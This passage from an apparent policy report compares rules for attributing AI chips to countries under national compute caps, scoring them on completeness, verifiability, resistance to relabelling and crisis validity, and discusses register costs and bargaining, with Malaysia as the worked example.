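The scores below assume a shared register and the same definitions everywhere. They are judgements, and adding them up would imply that the five tests matter equally.

| Rule | Completeness | No unintended double counting | Verifiability | Resistance to relabelling | Validity in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Fair | Good | Good | Good | Fair |
| Ownership, by ultimate parent | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair |
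| Control, by operator | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| User | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Location, except long foreign rentals | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Host and owner accounts | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Every state with a claim | Good | Fair | Poor | Good | Fair |
| Strongest claim only | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Split by thirds | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair | Poor |

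*Single and combined rules on the five tests.*

Counting chips by location, owner or user alone leaves gaps. A location count misses smuggled chips, with or without the exception for rentals, and an ownership count misses chips whose owners are unknown. A user count is the least complete because it misses idle chips and those with hidden tenants. Keeping separate host and owner accounts is more complete, since a chip missing from one may appear in the other. Counting every claim includes a chip if at least one party linked to it is known, and the strongest-claim rule goes down its list of claims until it finds a known party. Splitting each chip between countries leaves part of it unassigned when the tenant is hidden.

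Location and ownership score well on double counting because a chip is in one place at a time and normally has one ultimate parent. The exception for rentals avoids double counting if chips added to the tenant's entry are subtracted from the host's. Host and owner accounts are totaled separately, and the shares in a split add up to one. Control and the strongest-claim rule are harder to apply because several companies can hold administrator passwords, and resellers create a similar problem for a user count. Counting every claim duplicates chips on purpose, but it gets only a fair score because the size of the overlap is unpredictable.

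Inspectors can count chips in a hall and check owners against invoices and audited accounts. Passwords and hidden tenants are much harder to check. A combined rule is only as easy to verify as its hardest entry, so three of the five are hard to verify. The exception for rentals is a little easier because it depends on a few long contracts.

Location is hard to relabel because moving a data hall is slow, while a leaseback or a shell company can change the owner or tenant on paper. Changing the operator is somewhat harder than that, since the company has to give up its passwords. A sale on paper would change the owner account but not the host account, and under the split it would move only a third of each chip. The exception gives companies a reason to sign eleven-month contracts, but those chips would go back on Malaysia's account, so they would still be counted. When every claim counts, a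 company has to cut all its links to a country to get its chips off that country's account.

In a crisis, counting by location overstates what a host could run after seizing the chips, and counting by ownership is wrong as soon as the host seizes them. Counting by control, and the strongest-claim rule that starts from it, are accurate only while the operator can still log in. Counts that credit chips to the Chinese lab work poorly because a tenant can lose access in minutes. Splitting the chips between countries also works poorly, because whichever country ends up with the data hall has all of them. Host and owner accounts show which chips two countries might fight over, but not which country would get them. Counting every claim gives the most that each country could have.

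### Paperwork, bargaining and the cost of hosting

A register needn't be expensive to run. The American nuclear database cost $4 million a year when GAO examined it, and it took data from about 420 organisations and processed about a million transaction records a year. A chip register limited to sites with at least 1,000 H100e would have covered at most about 20,000 sites at the end of 2025, given the world's stock at the time. Companies would bear more of the cost than the register's operator, because they would have to trace parent companies and tenants and update the entries when these changed.

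Paperwork can also influence what people buy. Some nuclear utilities prefer uranium without obligations because they don't have to keep separate records for it. Cloud customers might similarly avoid data halls with complicated ownership, even where the chips are cheaper.

Governments may not agree on what to record. *Securing N-Fuel Amid the India-Australia Annual Summit*, from the Indian research centre CAPSS, reports that India and Australia had been unable to agree on how to track Australian uranium beyond the normal international inspections. A chip register that lists tenants' names would raise more objections than one that lists tonnes of uranium.

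Separate host and owner caps would take more bargaining, because thirty countries would have to agree on 60 numbers instead of 30. Many of the extra numbers would hardly matter at first, since American and Chinese companies own more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute. Other countries could accept a common owner cap until one of their companies came close to it. A second set of caps would also give negotiators more to trade. Malaysia, for example, might accept a low owner cap in return for a high host cap.

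The most serious objection to counting a chip several times is that it can penalise countries that host other people's chips. If every claim counts, the example hall uses 36,000 H100e of cap room across four countries. The same chips in Texas, with an American owner and American tenants, use 10,000. Companies would have a strong reason to build at home, even if land and power were cheaper in Johor.

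Host and owner accounts don't have this bias built in. A hall in Texas uses 10,000 H100e on each of the two American accounts, while the hall in Johor uses 10,000 on Malaysia's host account and 10,000 on the American owner account. But Malaysia still needs a large enough host cap. At the world average per person, its cap would be about 86,000 H100e. Eight halls of this size would nearly fill that, leaving Malaysian companies little room for their own chips at home.

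Negotiators could count foreign-owned chips at a reduced rate on the host's account. At a quarter of the full rate, the example hall's 10,000 H100e would count as 2,500 against Malaysia's limit, and the country could host four times as many foreign-owned chips. A neighbour worried about seizure would object, because Malaysia could still take all 10,000.
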